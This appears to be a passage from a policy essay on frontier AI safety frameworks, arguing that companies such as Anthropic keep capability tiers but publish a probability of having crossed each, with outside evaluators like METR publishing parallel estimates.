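Anthropic could modestly improve its grades by publishing a probability range for each. For instance, "very low" could mean a yearly chance below one in 10,000, and "low" a chance between one in 10,000 and one in 100. These figures are invented, and Anthropic might not be able to defend them precisely. But it must have a rough idea of what it means by each grade, because it decided in August that the old word no longer fitted.

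### Tiers, risk limits or both

A framework could use capability tiers alone, as most do now, or replace them with limits on risk. It could also keep the tiers but state the probability of crossing each one, and require safeguards once that probability passes a set level.

| | Tiers alone | Risk thresholds alone | Tiers with a crossing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| When safeguards are due | The company determines that a model has reached the tier | The estimated chance of harm exceeds a limit | The chance of a crossing exceeds a set level, such as 10% |
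| What the company has to estimate | The model's abilities | Abilities, attackers, defences and damage | Abilities, and how sure it is of them |
| What outsiders learn | Yes or no | The size of the risk, if they trust the inputs | How close the decision was |
| Easiest way to avoid the safeguards | Call the evidence inconclusive | Adjust an input | Report a chance just below the set level |

Risk thresholds target the right quantity, and they may soon be workable for cyberattacks, where there are many incidents to learn from. For biological weapons and automated research, a company would be enforcing a precise limit with an estimate that could be ten times too high or too low. Using capability tiers alone avoids this problem, but it lets a company treat a model with a 48% chance of having reached a tier as if it had not.

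Keeping the tiers and adding a crossing probability looks like the best arrangement for now. The company would have to add only one estimate to what it already reports, and it knows more about its own model than anyone else does. Anthropic's policy already requires each Risk Report to discuss whether the company has crossed a threshold and how much risk remains, so the number would fit into an existing section. Harm estimates would still help set the probability at which safeguards are due. A company that chose 10% would in effect be saying that a missed crossing is ten times as bad as taking the precautions, and people could argue about whether ten is enough.

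A set level gives a company whose estimate is 12% a reason to report 9%. Any threshold creates this kind of incentive, but a probability is easier to understate than a test score. It would help if an outside evaluator with access to the same evidence published its own estimate at the same time. For the automated research threshold, Anthropic and METR would each have published a figure in August 2026. If those figures had been 9% and 45%, the gap would have been public that week instead of in November, when METR published its review.
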